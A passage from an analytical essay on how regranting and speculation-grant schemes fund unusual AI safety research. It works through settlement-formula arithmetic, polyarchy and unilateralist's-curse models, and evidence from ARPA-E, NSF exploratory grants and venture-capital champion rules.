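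The terms in Tallinn's example are generous. With a normaliser of 3, a Speculator gets back the full amount of a grant if its dollars are worth 33 cents each on average, and Alice's are worth 66 cents. If the other Speculators did about as well as Alice, everyone would get back nearly twice what they had granted. The programme grows whenever the settlement budget is larger than the total of the grants being settled. If the two are equal, a Speculator gains only if her grants are worth more per dollar than the group's average.

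The competition between speculators is easier to see when the settlement budget is smaller. Suppose Bea and Carl each have $200,000 and each grant $50,000. The Recommenders value Bea's grant at $45,000 in first dollars and Carl's, which went to a theorist they don't rate highly, at $10,000. Dividing a settlement budget of $110,000 by the $55,000 total gives a normaliser of 2. Bea's grant settles at $90,000, so her budget rises to $240,000. Carl's settles at $20,000, so his budget falls to $170,000. Together they have $410,000, $10,000 more than they started with, but Carl has lost $30,000.

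If both of them go on making the same kind of grant, and the Recommenders and Tallinn respond in the same way each time, their budgets move apart:

| Rounds settled | Bea's budget | Carl's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $240,000 | $170,000 |
| 2 | $280,000 | $140,000 |
| 4 | $360,000 | $80,000 |
| 6 | $440,000 | $20,000 |

After six rounds, Carl will have given $300,000 to theorists and can't afford another grant of $50,000. This would take around six years, since the fund now runs its main round about once a year. He could then give about $33,000 more from his last $20,000 and the shrinking amounts that come back from it. The formula therefore lets a stubborn Speculator spend considerably more than his original budget on work that the Recommenders don't like, as long as they give it some value.

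Carl would run out much faster if he granted his whole budget every round. Suppose he and Bea both do this, with the same value per dollar as before, and Tallinn always sets the settlement budget 10% above the total granted. After one round, Bea has $360,000 and Carl has $80,000. After two, she has about $461,000 and he has about $23,000. Carl loses a larger share of his budget in the second round because Bea makes most of the grants, which raises the average that his are measured against.

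### What the formula rewards

The formula may push Speculators towards conventional grants because it rewards them for predicting the choices of the next round's Recommenders. The strength of this effect depends partly on timing.

The Recommenders usually judge a speculation grant within about a year, before the recipient has had time to produce much, and the fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. The settlement is therefore a second opinion about how promising the work is, from people who have more applicants to compare it with. A Speculator who backs a five-year project doesn't lose budget just because it has no results after eight months, whereas a regrantor might if donors review track records every few months. But each grant settles only once, so if a theory that the Recommenders dismissed in 2026 turns out to be important in 2031, the Speculator who backed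 it early gets nothing under the formula.

The fund brings in new Recommenders each year, so a Speculator may have to make a grant without knowing who will evaluate it. The safest choice is a project that almost any panel would like. But the panels have been fairly predictable. Nine of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 made their names public, and five of those nine (Soares, Gyevnár, Solaiman, Watson and Mowshowitz) are also on the public list of Speculators. Solaiman, Watson and Mowshowitz had been Recommenders in 2024 as well. A Speculator who backed a theorist in early 2025 had a good chance of a sympathetic evaluation from Soares.

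One sympathetic Recommender is usually enough in the main round, but it is less clear whether one is enough at settlement. The fund says only that the software combines the Recommenders' opinions using their marginal value functions and a total budget that Tallinn sets. If this works as it does in the main round, a grant that one Recommender loves and the rest dislike could still settle well. If the result is closer to an average, grants like Carl's will nearly always lose money, and the Speculators who make them will gradually lose influence.

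Some Recommenders are also Speculators, which creates problems that leaving out a person's own estimates doesn't solve. A Recommender who is also a Speculator can still praise her grantees in the meetings where the others revise their curves. Because the settlement budget is fixed, she would also gain slightly by marking down other Speculators' grants, which lowers the total first-dollar value and raises the normaliser for everyone, including her. There is no sign that anybody has done this, and a Recommender who cared about the applicants would have good reason not to, since the same estimates help decide how much the applicants receive.

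Another objection is that the formula may reward too much risk. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertised the grants on the EA Forum, a commenter asked what would happen if a project had a 10% chance of looking far better than everything else in the round but was harmful on balance. If a grant's value can't fall below zero, the Speculator benefits if the project succeeds but loses nothing extra if it does harm.

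The objection holds under the fund's formula, but only for extreme bets. Suppose a round has $1 million in speculation grants and a $1 million settlement budget, and one of the grants is a $50,000 long shot of this kind. If it succeeds, the Recommenders consider its first dollar ten times as valuable as the next best in the round. The formula counts that dollar as $1 and scales down all the others to match. Dollars in the other grants then average 5 cents instead of the usual 50, so the other $950,000 is worth $47,500 in first dollars. The long shot is worth close to $50,000, which earns it just over half of the settlement budget, about $513,000. A 10% chance of $513,000 is worth about $51,000, slightly more than the grant cost. The fund's description includes a maximum for first-dollar values but no penalty for harm.

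The same sums favour a harmless long shot, such as a strange idea in alignment theory that would matter enormously if it were right. But the Speculator profits only if the Recommenders see its importance by the next round. That could happen with a project that produces striking results in a few months, but it is much less likely with a mathematical programme whose own researchers expect to need ten years.

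### The ticket to the main round

Speculation grants also guarantee entry to the main round, and Speculators probably make many of them for that reason more than from a wish to speculate. Speculators can approve a grant until two weeks after the application deadline, so they can first see who else has applied. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, and they may ignore the others. A Recommender can also add an application that has no grant, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls whitelisting, but this is rare. The fund's figure that over 95% of evaluated applications had a speculation grant excludes applicants that were never evaluated.

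A small grant is enough for entry. On the 2024 list, 71 of the 80 recommended organisations had received speculation grants, and 42 of those 71 had received $20,000 or less. Small grants are also attractive to Speculators, because an applicant's first dollars are worth the most under the formula. A $20,000 grant will usually settle at a better rate than a $200,000 grant to the same group, and a Speculator with $400,000 risks only 5% of it.

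This helps unusual research, because a Speculator can use a small grant to put it in front of the Recommenders and see whether one of them likes it. In 2024 Eisenstat Research Directions, an alignment theory project, received a speculation grant of $20,000. Recommenders in the Freedom Track, a part of the round for work on AI and human freedom, then recommended $103,000, while the other Recommenders recommended nothing. The project needed the support of one Speculator and one small group of Recommenders, not a majority.

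It is also a barrier, since an idea that appeals to none of about 40 people will rarely reach the Recommenders. In 2024, nine of the 80 recommended organisations had no speculation grant and presumably got in by whitelisting or some other exception. The Fairness Track, a part of the round for work on using AI to help people with little power, supported eight of the nine, including three projects at Brown University, the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Rhode Island. Its Recommenders had found projects they wanted to fund that no Speculator had backed. Nobody on the 2024 panel seems to have done the same for alignment theory.

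In 2026 the fund added three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and its own Recommenders. Speculators now say which round should consider an application, and can move it if they think it has a better chance in another. The fund told them that proposals it might not have funded in the past could now be considered. A Speculator who likes unusual projects therefore has more panels to try and a better chance that one will value her grant. But none of the new themes covers alignment theory, which still needs a supporter among the main round's Recommenders.

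## What theory predicts when many people can each say yes

In both schemes, one person's approval is enough to release money. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging the same judges, who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, every judge must approve a project in turn. In a polyarchy, any judge can approve a project alone, so an applicant rejected by one can try the next. A ministry with several layers of sign-off is roughly a hierarchy, and a group of regrantors is roughly a polyarchy.

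Letting any one of several people approve a grant changes which errors are common, without improving anybody's judgement. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and each judge approves 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. One judge funds 12 good projects and 16 bad ones. If either of two independent judges can approve a project, they fund about 17 good and 29 bad. If both must approve, they fund about 7 good and 3 bad.

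Choosing the polyarchy over the hierarchy therefore adds about 10 good projects and 26 bad ones. This is worthwhile if a good project achieves more than 2.7 times as much as a bad one wastes. Supporters of hits-based giving think the ratio is much higher in research.

The trade-off gets worse as the group grows. With 20 judges like these, almost every good project finds an approver, but so do 99% of the bad ones, so the group barely selects. To be selective, either each judge has to become much stricter or limited budgets have to force a choice. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, working out how many members should have to agree before a project goes ahead and how large the committee should be when every evaluation costs something.

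### Twenty regrantors and one odd project

The same reasoning applies to an unusual proposal, such as a new mathematical theory of agency. Suppose each of 20 regrantors would fund it with probability 5%, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of them funds it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A single decision-maker with the same taste would fund the proposal 5% of the time. If the 20 people were just as doubtful but decided by majority vote, it would pass about once in two billion attempts. Requiring one co-signer instead would cut the 64% chance to 26%, and requiring two would cut it to about 8%.

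The rule also changes the mix of projects. If each regrantor would fund a conventional proposal with probability 30%, then from 100 odd proposals and 100 conventional ones, a single judge would fund 5 odd and 30 conventional, making 14% of the funded projects odd. The 20 regrantors would fund about 64 odd projects and practically all the conventional ones, making 39% odd. Replacing one judge with 20 regrantors multiplies the number of odd projects by about 13 but conventional ones by only about 3, because the group runs out of conventional proposals.

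The chance that at least one regrantor says yes depends heavily on how independent their judgements are. If they always agree, perhaps because they all trust the same few experts, the chance stays at 5%, whether there are 20 of them or 200. Real groups fall between full independence and perfect agreement. If the 20 people form five circles of four, and the members of each circle always agree but the circles judge independently, the chance is 23%.

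The 5% average can also come from regrantors with very different tastes. If 19 would never fund a theory project and the twentieth, a theorist, always would, the average is still 5% but the project is certain to get money. For a given average, an odd project is more likely to be funded the more the regrantors differ. A donor could get the same 64% from one regrantor who had a 64% chance of liking the project, but to choose that person the donor would have to know in advance which odd subject deserved support. Spreading the money among people with different tastes can cover subjects the donor has never heard of.

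This arithmetic doesn't show whether the lone supporter understands something her colleagues don't or has made a mistake. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of a panel would turn down. Wang ranked the rejected papers by how far the highest score stood above the second highest, after adjusting for the panel's average. Other researchers later cited the papers ranked highest about as often as papers drawn by lottery. Papers with the highest average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points.

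A champion's enthusiasm may contain less information than supporters of the rule assume. But citations are a hard test for heterodox work, because researchers in popular fields collect them more easily. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the papers. And a reviewer who gives a high score, unlike a regrantor, isn't spending a budget she could have used elsewhere. Still, the claim that regrantors pick more varied projects than a panel would is easier to defend than the claim that they pick better ones, which needs evidence beyond the arithmetic.

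### When money and time run short

So far the regrantors could fund everything they liked. In the example, each likes about 35 of the 200 proposals, 5 odd and 30 conventional. If each has money for only 5 grants and chooses at random among the proposals they like, the chance that a given odd project finds a funder drops from 64% to 13%. Odd projects get 14% of the money, the same share that a single judge would have given them, and adding regrantors increases the number of grants without changing that share.

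More grants go to odd projects if regrantors avoid projects that somebody else has already funded, because the popular conventional proposals run out first and later regrantors have to look further down their lists. With 100 grants, about 22 would go to odd projects instead of 14. Manifund's advice against duplicating what larger funders do and the rule that Speculators should tell each other about their grants both have some of this effect.

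A regrantor wouldn't choose at random. She would start with the projects that excite her most, so an odd project benefits only if she loves it, not if she merely finds it acceptable. Tight budgets may also make people more cautious. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different reviewer scores. The researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, and those who knew the subject best had the strongest preference. This preference weakened as budgets got tighter but never quite disappeared.

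Time is limited too. Twenty regrantors who each work five hours a month have 1,200 hours a year in total. If they all read all 200 proposals, each can spend 18 minutes per proposal, with no time left for interviews or write-ups. If each reads only a third of the proposals, chosen at random, the 64% falls to 29% even with unlimited money.

It therefore matters a lot which proposals reach which judge. *Organizational Selection of Innovation* (Böttcher and Klingebiel, 2024) simulated groups that had to pick a few projects from a long list. Each judge saw a project's true quality plus a random error, which was larger for projects further from the judge's own field. Majority voting did badly when the group could fund only a few projects. In many cases, the best method was for every judge to rank the projects and then to add up the ranks. Leaving the choice to one person was almost always worse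 than pooling opinions, except when the organisation knew who the experts were and could send each project to the right one.

Regranting schemes do some of this matching informally. Becker, for example, preferred to leave comparisons of research agendas to regrantors who were better placed to make them. But an applicant whom nobody knows may never reach the one person who could judge her work. Böttcher and Klingebiel also measured only the total quality of the chosen projects, not their variety. A pooled ranking could produce the better portfolio by that measure and still never fund a theory that only one judge understands.

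### The same sum for a harmful project

Having many regrantors makes dangerous projects, as well as odd ones, more likely to be funded. Suppose a project would do real damage, for instance by publishing a method that helps people build weapons, and each of 20 regrantors has an independent 2% chance of mistaking it for a good one and funding it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

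When anybody in a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this general problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their imaginary cases, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. He means well, and his judgement need not be worse than his colleagues'.

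In their model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

They suggest that people share their information before anybody acts, or hold a majority vote, which in their simulations came close to the result of knowing the true value. If people can't communicate, each can raise her own standard by asking how good the project must look to her to be worth doing if everyone else has turned it down. When the true values also have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero, the best threshold for acting is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

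Applying these remedies to every grant would defeat the purpose of regranting, because regrantors who funded only what most of their colleagues would approve would make much the same choices as a committee. Most grants that go wrong waste money but do little other harm, and the argument for hits-based giving already allows for that waste. The curse is a reason for caution about the smaller number of projects that could hurt people outside the scheme, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

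Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity, because mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed started much of what people now regard as progress. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies largely on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some excess of it did good, whereas modern science rewards originality and may no longer need that excess. For AI safety, much depends on how cautious the big funders are. If they already avoid strange projects, some extra unilateral giving improves the field's balance.

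### What a veto does

The schemes also have a direct safeguard because the host can refuse to pay. A project therefore needs one enthusiastic regrantor and a host who doesn't object, which adds a short hierarchy on top of the polyarchy.

Suppose the host blocks 90% of harmful projects and 10% of harmless odd ones. The harmful project's chance of funding falls from 33% to about 3%, while the odd project's falls only from 64% to 58%. Few donors would refuse that trade-off, but it depends on the host telling dangerous projects from merely strange ones. If the host blocks half of both kinds, the chances fall to 17% and 32%, so the odd project loses more percentage points than the harmful one.

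Heterodox research is especially vulnerable to this second kind of veto. A generalist can see that a weapons project is dangerous or a payment is illegal, but may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar theory is profound, worthless or risky. The veto blocks less good research if the host checks only for illegality and harm and leaves merit to the regrantor. Manifund comes close to this, since it expects to defer to its regrantors in most cases. That deference also makes it more likely that a harmful project that looks plausible gets funded.

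Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto can produce the same curse in reverse. If any one of several people can block a project, the most pessimistic of them decides. Suppose a lawyer, two staff members, a trustee and the donor must all approve a grant, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good but unusual one. If they object independently, they will stop 23% of such grants. That figure excludes the grants that regrantors never propose because they expect a refusal, which leave no public record.

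### Judging before and judging after

A funder can judge research as a proposal or after the results are in, and the timing affects which projects people choose. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) modelled the difference in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, assuming that scientists value an experiment by how much it changes people's beliefs.

Their example is an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In the field, 70% of researchers are almost certain that there is none, and 30% are almost certain that there is. The result is worth 1 to each researcher it proves wrong and nothing to the rest. An investigator who believes in Martian life expects to surprise 70% of her colleagues, so if they judge her work after the experiment, she expects it to be worth 0.7 to them on average.

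If the believer must first persuade those colleagues to fund the experiment, they judge it by their own beliefs about what it will find. Reviewers who care only about what they themselves would learn value it at 0, since each is sure it will confirm what he already thinks. If reviewers care about what the whole field would learn, the 70% who doubt Martian life each value it at 0.3 and the other 30% value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.42. That is still less than the 0.7 the believer expects if judged on results, because she can no longer benefit from disagreeing with the majority. A sceptic, who expects to surprise only 30% of the field, would do better with these reviewers than if judged on results.

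Gross and Bergstrom think this explains why grant proposals are more cautious than the work that leading journals publish. They cite a survey of scientists who received Fast Grants, the COVID-19 scheme that Manifund took as a model. In the survey, 44% said they would pursue hypotheses other people considered unlikely if they had steady money to spend as they liked.

Regranting removes part of the judging before a grant is made, because the researcher has to persuade only one regrantor. How far that regrantor can rely on her own beliefs depends on how others judge her afterwards. If donors reward regrantors whose projects produced important results, a regrantor who was right when others were wrong does well. If evaluators instead judge the project's promise without seeing results, their beliefs replace hers.

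The Survival and Flourishing Fund settles most grants for long research projects before there are any results, so in Gross and Bergstrom's terms it is still judging beforehand. Suppose a Speculator gives $50,000 to a theory programme. She thinks the programme has a 40% chance of an important result within ten years, while the next round's Recommenders put the chance at 5%. Assume for simplicity that a grant leading to an important result adds $500,000 to her budget. If the Fund waited ten years to settle the grant, she would expect $200,000. If it settles within a year, the result is still unknown, so the Recommenders have to use their own 5% estimate and she gets $25,000, half of what she spent.

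*Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) raises a similar concern about a US National Science Foundation trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. It argues that the trial's bonuses for good reviewing would discourage applicants from backing a high-risk proposal if they expected the group to disagree. Both systems give people a reason to predict the consensus, which by definition doesn't favour unusual projects.

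Waiting for results also has problems. The Long-Term Future Fund lasted nine years, so a fund that promises a settlement in ten years could close before then. Gross and Bergstrom also found that scientists avoid questions their peers consider settled even when their work is judged afterwards, because peers who are sure enough will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. If most evaluators regard a branch of alignment theory as a dead end, a theorist may need more than one good theorem to change their minds. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) shows how risky research suffers when nobody can observe how much effort or risk a scientist took on.

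### When more judges mean more heterodox work

Adding judges should get more unorthodox research funded if they form their views independently, each has enough money to act on her views, and nobody punishes them for unpopular grants.

An odd project's chance of finding a supporter depends more on whether people have independent outlooks than on whether they have different employers. Six of the 34 people on Manifund's 2026 list work at Anthropic. If each person had a 5% chance of funding the project and all 34 judged independently, it would have an 83% chance of finding at least one supporter. If those six always agreed and everybody else judged independently, the chance would still be 77%. If the whole list amounted to only five separate opinions, it would be 23%. The first category on Manifund's list is past regrantors, which is a sensible way to find people with good records but adds few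 new opinions.

Agreement among funders does less harm after one of them has said yes, as when Weinberg and Kidd followed Hubinger in funding Timaeus. If all three had consulted the same sceptical expert beforehand, the project might have received no money.

The amount of money per judge matters because some projects cost more than one small budget. Here are three ways of dividing $1.75 million among regrantors who each have a 5% chance of liking a given project, judge independently and put in as much as the project needs:

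| Division of the money | Chance of fully funding a $50,000 project | Chance of fully funding a $250,000 project |
|---|---|---|
| 35 people with $50,000 | 83% | 3% |
| 7 people with $250,000 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 person with $1.75 million | 5% | 5% |

With the smallest budgets, the larger project needs five supporters, which is most of the difficulty of persuading a committee. Many small budgets are therefore good for starting unusual work, while fewer large ones are better for work that needs a team or several years. The table makes the middle row look slightly better than it is, since a regrantor with $250,000 may hesitate to spend it all on one odd project.

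Penalties for unpopular grants make each regrantor less likely to say yes. If the fear of looking foolish cuts each regrantor's chance of funding an odd project from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that at least one of 20 funds it falls from 64% to 40%. The scheme would need about 40 regrantors to get back to 64%. The penalty can be a smaller budget or a social cost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that if a speculation grant is poorly received in the main round, this can hurt both their reputation and that of the Speculator who recommended it.

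Every scheme needs some penalties, because donors must be able to stop giving money to people with bad judgement. Ideally, a regrantor would lose influence when her projects failed after a fair trial, not when her colleagues disliked them at the start. But if a project needs ten years, donors will have only her colleagues' opinions to judge it by for most of that time.

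## What experiments in science and venture funding show about individual discretion

Science agencies and venture capital firms have let individuals overrule panels for decades, and some have kept good enough records for researchers to check the results. Most of the research covers whether individuals choose more unusual projects than panels do and whether those projects achieve more. Less of it covers whether the projects keep their funding long enough to finish. None of the studies below is a full experiment, in which a funder would randomly assign applications from one pool to individuals or a panel and then follow both groups for years.

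### Do individuals choose more unusual projects?

The best comparison comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research. Its programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each designs a programme with a specific goal, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals. About three outside reviewers score each proposal, but the director can disregard their reviews when recommending which to fund. The agency's head almost always agrees with the director's recommendations.

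In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) analysed the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each programme, they worked out which proposals a panel would have chosen by average score alone if it had funded the same number as the programme did (9 of 74 in the battery programme, for example). Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% scored too low to make the panel's list. Random selection would have made the figure about 69%, so the directors did pay some attention to the reviews.

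Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to fund those with more varied scores. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal scoring 5, 3 and 1 was about 27 percentage points more likely to get money than one scoring 3, 3 and 3. A high score from one reviewer helped, and a low score from another did no detectable harm. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the result for varied scores weakened, but the result for a single high score became stronger.

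Disagreement among reviewers is only a rough sign that a project is unusual. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. ARPA-E's directors favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", but that word appeared in just 2% of reviews, and the word "novel" made no difference. Directors also liked to fund several approaches to the same technical goal, so some of their choices may reflect a wish for variety. A director who sees all 74 proposals can plan that variety, while twenty regrantors choosing separately get it only by luck or by talking to each other.

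The US National Science Foundation went further and let its officers award grants on their own authority, without outside reviewers. From 1990 to 2006 they made 4,972 Small Grants for Exploratory Research, totaling $284 million. The rules at first allowed up to $200,000 over two years, but most grants were smaller and shorter. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) draws on 20 interviews with officers, a survey of more than 4,000 recipients with an 80% response rate, and an analysis of citations to the funded work.

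A quarter of the recipients said that a panel's likely reaction was extremely important in deciding to seek one of these grants. They expected reviewers to find the idea too risky, too new, too controversial or contrary to accepted views. One biologist suspected that gene activity in the brain shaped how honeybees behave, but held back from a full proposal because geneticists didn't consider the honeybee a workable animal for such research. Recipients may have misjudged the panels, and Wagner and Alexander had no reliable way to check.

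The officers could have spent up to 5% of the agency's budget this way, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward its staff for taking risks. ARPA-E gave its directors similar freedom and they made bolder choices, perhaps because they leave after a few years and have no career at the agency to protect. The Good Science Project, a newsletter on research funding, has proposed hiring programme managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants, which would at least stop the grants from competing with an officer's main work.

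Some of a committee's caution may come from its individual members, and abolishing the committee wouldn't remove that part. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition at a research university that assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so they couldn't pick proposals they already liked. Across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The study covered only one competition, and it didn't measure later results, so it can't show whether the novel proposals deserved higher scores.

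Panels appear to have the same weakness. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), a study of how panels select research and development projects, argues that some novelty increases the share of its requested money a project receives, but too much counts against the project.

Denmark's Villum Foundation tries to correct for this with golden tickets. Under the 2025 rules in its *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application. Each member can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. In *Villum Experiment 2025*, the foundation says that consensus decisions may exclude ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance". Recipients get up to 2 million Danish kroner, roughly $300,000, for up to two years.

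This champion rule is much weaker than regranting. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of championing an odd application, it would have a 14% chance of getting a decisive vote from the three who read it, compared with 66% if all 21 read it. Each reviewer also has only one such vote for all the applications she reads.

There is little evidence so far that the golden tickets bring in more original research. Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* reports on interviews with 24 recipients, who thought mainstream funding was conservative and controlling. But they had all just benefited from the alternative, and the foundation paid for the study. The scheme also combines golden tickets with anonymous applications and independent scoring, so even a clear rise in originality would be hard to credit to the tickets alone.

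### Do their choices turn out better?

Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each finished ARPA-E project had produced a publication, a patent application or "market engagement", meaning a sign of commercial progress such as private investment or a new company. They then compared projects that the imaginary panel would have rejected with those it would have funded, adjusting for programme, type of organisation and award size.

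| Result by the end of 2015 (market engagement: February 2016) | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for projects the panel would have rejected | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market engagement | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
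| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |

The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and they are wide enough to include a substantial advantage or disadvantage. Goldstein and Kearney also repeated the comparison using each proposal's lowest and highest scores. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce anything on the list. With 15 comparisons, one or two differences this strong would be expected by chance.

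This comparison leaves out the proposals that reviewers liked and directors turned down, because ARPA-E never funded them. The directors' surprising choices did about as well as their conventional ones, but a panel's full portfolio might have done better or worse than either. Six years is also short for energy research, where Goldstein and Kearney expect the real impact to take decades.

Panel scores often barely predict success, so it isn't necessarily impressive that the low-scoring projects ARPA-E's directors chose did as well as the panel's favourites. Wang cites an analysis of 6,873 heart, lung and blood research grants in which the ranking was only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying those that later produced a highly cited paper. When stimulus money let the same US institute fund 165 grants below its usual cut-off, they earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants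 above it. ARPA-E's directors may have had private insight that made up for the low scores, or the scores may have contained too little information for ignoring them to make a difference.

Wagner and Alexander reported that more than 10% of the National Science Foundation's exploratory grants led to transformative results. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had suggested a rate of about 3% for research in general. In the early 1990s, for example, one exploratory grant helped researchers test whether they could detect DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. Nobody had yet proposed sequencing DNA this way in a refereed paper, and the method later became an active field of research.

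That case is convincing, but the percentage is harder to believe. Wagner and Alexander equate these successes with "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry", and 10% of 4,972 grants would mean nearly 500 new fields in 16 years. They found their case studies through recipients' claims and officers' comments, then checked them against citations and other documents. They had no control group and argue that a valid one was impossible. They take the high success rate as a sign that officers avoided risk, which is reasonable if the rate is right.

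Venture capital firms have a clearer measure of success and a strong reason to care about it. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest US firms for *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020) and received 35 replies. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of firms used a "champion" rule, which let a single partner approve a deal whatever the others thought. Another 30% let a single partner approve a deal unless somebody vetoed it. The share using the champion rule fell to 20% for the next stage and fell further for mature companies. Most of these firms invest at every stage, so the difference comes more from the type of investment than the type of firm.

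*Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, reports that the firms say they do this to "catch outliers". The paper's mathematical model shows when this works. Suppose each start-up costs 10 and its value is the sum of five traits, such as technology, team and market, and each of five partners can judge one trait. One start-up's traits are worth 60, −3, −3, −3 and −3. Its total value is 48, but a majority vote would reject it because four of the five partners see only a weakness. Another start-up's traits are worth 3 each. Its total value is 15, which is more than it costs, but it may find no champion because no partner sees anything exciting.

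The champion rule is the better choice if a few extreme successes produce most of the value and each owes its success to one outstanding trait. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost is 55.7% under a champion rule and 20.2% under a majority rule. Actual returns support the first condition. Among 8,603 investment rounds, nearly half returned nothing, while the top 1% returned at least 125 times the money invested in seed rounds and at least 20 times in the latest-stage rounds.

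But the survey records how firms say they vote, and Malenko and colleagues didn't compare the returns of firms using different rules. Their example also assumes that partners judge independently, which they acknowledge exaggerates the advantage of a champion. If partners push pet projects for private reasons, the advantage can disappear, and a more conventional vote may do better.

People can also vote differently when one vote can decide. In the model, a partner who knows that her approval alone will fund a project demands stronger evidence, while a partner who needs two colleagues to agree can also rely on their judgement. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) found the same tendency in how people actually vote, and concluded that changing the threshold may not have the effect an organisation intends. If voters adjust in this way, switching to a one-vote rule would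 fund fewer extra projects than a count of past votes suggests.

Wang tested the golden-ticket idea on rejected conference papers. Having one strong supporter predicted a paper's later citations no better than a lottery did. Ranking the papers by how much their reviewers disagreed, in either direction, did slightly better, but showed no clear advantage over the lottery.

This may be compatible with the ARPA-E evidence, because Wang's rule selected papers from scores alone, whereas an ARPA-E director read the reviewers' comments and the applicant's replies and could judge the subject herself. Divided scores might therefore help find proposals that deserve a second look from an expert, while being nearly useless as a reason to fund them. A trial could test this by comparing projects that a reviewer championed with projects picked from the same pile by score. The National Science Foundation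 proposed golden-ticket trials in its 2027 budget request but, according to Wang, included no plan for evaluating the outcomes.

### Does the support last?

The exploratory grants provide the best evidence on longer support. Two-thirds of the recipients who answered the survey had used their results in an ordinary grant proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won funding, 18% had been rejected and the rest were awaiting a decision. Ordinary applicants to the agency succeeded less than a quarter of the time in 2005. Recipients with disappointing results presumably didn't apply, so the grants can't explain the whole difference. Still, roughly 40% of the respondents went from a small grant that one officer approved to a larger one that passed the usual review.

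For most of these projects, an individual had discretion over the initial grant and a panel decided whether to continue funding. This suits research that can produce a striking preliminary result within a year or two much better than it suits a slow mathematical programme. Wagner and Alexander also found that the grants were too short for researchers to recruit and train students, which matters in a field with few specialists.

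Venture capital firms make the same switch within one organisation. A start-up needs only one enthusiastic partner at the seed stage, but it usually has to persuade most of the partners later, when it has customers and revenue to examine. At ARPA-E, the average project ran for 2.7 years, about six months longer than first planned. A director's term lasts about three years unless the agency renews it, so an unusual project that needs more time may have to persuade the director's successor to support it.

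A funder that wants to support difficult research for longer may do better to change the terms of its grants than to change who approves them. Wang thinks the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work is a 2011 study of life scientists by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. The scheme they studied tolerated failure over a long period, and its success had little to do with scored proposals.

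### What carries over to AI safety

The most careful study, of ARPA-E, covers grants much larger than a typical regrant. The average ARPA-E project received $2.4 million, more than Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away in total from their 2025 budgets. The exploratory grants are much closer in size, at a little over $50,000 each, but they have no control group. They do suggest that a small grant can turn an unfamiliar idea into a proposal that a larger funder will accept, as several of Manifund's early grants did.

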